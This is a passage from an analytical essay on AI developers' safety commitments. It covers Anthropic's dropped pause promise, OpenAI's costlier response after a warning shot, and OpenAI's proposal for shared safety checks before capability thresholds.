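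But the same cases suggest that a description of a risk is enough to prompt action mainly when acting requires little sacrifice. Anthropic describes its 2025 protections as affordable. Its promise to pause also rested on a description, written in 2023 when its models did little more than chat, and it dropped the promise before having to keep it. A warning shot seems to lead companies to accept somewhat more sacrifice. After one, OpenAI delayed training by some weeks and accepted using a fifth more computing power for the work it monitors.

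OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on limits in advance, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone falls behind its rivals, and shared limits would reduce that disadvantage. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it. Anthropic had trouble with the same details in its own thresholds, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that didn't know where the danger began almost never stopped short of it.
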